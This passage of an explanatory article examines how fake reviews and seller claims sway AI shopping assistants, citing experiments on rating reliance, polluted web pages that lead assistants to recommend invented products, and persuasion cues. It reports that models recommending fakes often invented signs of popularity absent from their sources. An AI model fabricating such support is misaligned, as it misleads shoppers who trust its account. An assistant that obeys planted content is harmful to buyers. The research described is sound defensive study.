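| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Faking an extra tenth of a star is cheap when a product has few reviews. If a product has 200 reviews averaging 4.3 stars, 34 fake five-star reviews will raise a simple average to 4.4. That increase could double the product's share of GPT-4.1's purchases. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would react less.

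Cherep and colleagues did make that comparison, giving 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. Fourteen of the models were 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating. For the people, the difference was 5 points, which could have been due to chance. The human sample was small, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the models and the people.

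The models' reliance on ratings is a problem even when every review is honest. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. The models were also inconsistent. Allouah and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. It chose a lower-rated one about 29 per cent of the time.

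These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. Even a minor update can change which products a model picks. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of AI product recommendations (2026), points out that most such research uses developer interfaces and queries written by researchers, so consumer apps may behave differently. The listings in Allouah and colleagues' shop had no review text, so the results show how models respond to ratings and review counts but not to a well-written fake.

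### Tests with false evidence

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested whether false web content could lead AI assistants to recommend products that don't exist. The study was partly a response to a Chinese television investigation that March, which exposed companies using fake reviews to get invented brands into the top recommendations of popular assistants. In the main experiment, all 12 models recommended fake products, at rates ranging from about 13 per cent of cases to about 74 per cent.

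The models did worst on restaurants, personal services and food supplements, and best on phones and computers, where they already had information about the real brands. When they recommended a fake product, they often invented signs of popularity, such as a community discussion that wasn't in their sources. An AI assistant can therefore add its own false praise to what a broker supplied.

The defences were disappointing. Telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help, and it made the commercial models easier to fool on average. Two filters stopped more fakes but also suppressed 52 to 79 per cent of legitimate recommendations. Favouring credible sources helped every model but removed only about a sixth of the fakes.

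Luo and Chen gave the models pages that were already polluted, so their percentages don't show how often an ordinary user gets a fake recommendation. That also depends on how often such pages reach the assistant. Several of the models have since been replaced, but larger models in the test weren't consistently safer than smaller ones, so newer models may still have the problem.

Sellers can also influence AI shoppers with a single sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much more a product could cost before AI models stopped choosing it because of a claim of popularity or expert endorsement. With each of six kinds of wording, the models chose the promoted product at least 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal, but the premium at which they stopped favouring it ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. Responding to a popularity claim isn't necessarily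 a mistake, since the claim may be true and useful, but the models had no evidence for it beyond the seller's statement.

### Whether assistants make fake reviews more or less effective

Assistants could well use reviews better than people do. Few participants in the human mock shop seemed to read the reviews closely, whereas an assistant can read hundreds of them, compare several sites and check the seller's refund terms. It can also follow the user's priorities. When Cherep and colleagues told models that a user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) suggests that assistants working for users could counter the algorithm Amazon uses to choose a default seller.

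An assistant that reads the full text of every review also reads the fake ones. It might be misled by a detailed, invented account of a kettle's first month, which a hurried shopper who looks only at the stars would never read. The falling cost of writing such accounts could therefore matter more as assistants do more of the reading.

Assistants can also spread one mistake to many shoppers. Suppose a fake campaign would fool one shopper in five. If 1,000 people choose separately, about 200 will buy the product. If they all ask the same assistant and the campaign fools it, it may recommend the product to all 1,000. Allouah and colleagues found signs of this concentration, as models never chose some brands of stapler. But a developer who fixes the fault protects all 1,000 users at once, which a warning banner cannot do.

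A simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) gives some support to both views. Twelve AI sellers offered cars to twelve AI buyers, who rated the sellers after each purchase. When one dishonest operator controlled nine of the sellers, those nine earned only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue, so the buyers avoided many bad deals. But the buyers did not systematically use the large gap in ratings between honest and dishonest sellers, and they bid less often as fraud became more common. The ratings also came from purchases in the simulation, which makes sellers easier to judge than in a market where brokers can post fake reviews.

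The case for AI assistants still rests mostly on what they could do, while several experiments show how false or unsupported claims mislead them. Assistants give fake reviews more influence when they treat star ratings as facts, but they could reduce that influence by checking ratings against evidence that sellers can't easily buy.

### Alternatives to open reviews

Return rates are one possible source of such evidence. A platform knows how many customers send a product back, and returning something takes more effort than leaving a star rating. But people also return clothes because they don't fit, keep cheap rubbish because posting it back isn't worth the trouble, and find out too late that a kettle won't last a year. Paid reviewers can also distort the return rate, because they usually keep the product. If 30 of 100 real customers return a kettle and 50 paid reviewers keep theirs, the rate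 falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Arranging this is still expensive, since every paid reviewer has to make a purchase.

The wording of a return rate also affects AI shoppers' choices. Buecheler and colleagues described the same rate as either nine in ten buyers keeping a product or one in ten returning it. The AI shoppers strongly preferred the product with the positive wording and would accept one of the largest price premiums in the study to get it. A platform would therefore need to show return rates in the same format for every product.

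**Expert tests** measure things that most customers can't, such as whether a car seat protects a child in a crash. They can also be a better guide than honest reviews. Even without fake reviews, most participants in the human mock shop did not choose the product that Which? had rated best. But testing is slow and expensive, so it leaves out many new and obscure products, which are the ones for which fake reviews are most useful.

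AI shoppers already respond strongly to expert opinion. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, the most effective message was a claim that a product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. But the researchers had added that claim to the page themselves. Unless assistants check such claims with Wirecutter itself, sellers could fake endorsements as easily as reviews.

Guarantees give buyers evidence of quality because they cost more for sellers of bad products. If replacing a kettle costs £12, a one-year guarantee costs 36p per kettle sold when 3 per cent fail, but £3.60 when 30 per cent do, so a seller who expects many failures has good reason not to offer one. AI shoppers give some weight to such terms. They were less likely to choose a product when Cherep and colleagues labelled it as a final sale with no returns. But a seller who plans to disappear can promise anything, so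 a guarantee is much more informative if the marketplace holds the money or pays the claim itself.

**People the shopper knows** are harder for a broker to recruit, and she can ask them follow-up questions. But she may not know anyone who owns the product. If one person in 500 has a particular kettle and she can ask 150 people, the chance that at least one of them has it is only about 26 per cent. Friends are more useful for choosing a local dentist or builder, whom several of them may have used.

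In YouGov's poll, 43 per cent of adults under 35 used sites such as TikTok, Instagram and Reddit to read about other people's experiences with online shops, compared with 21 per cent of those over 55. These posts may not fill the gap, because most of the people writing them are still strangers to the reader, and sellers can pay them too.
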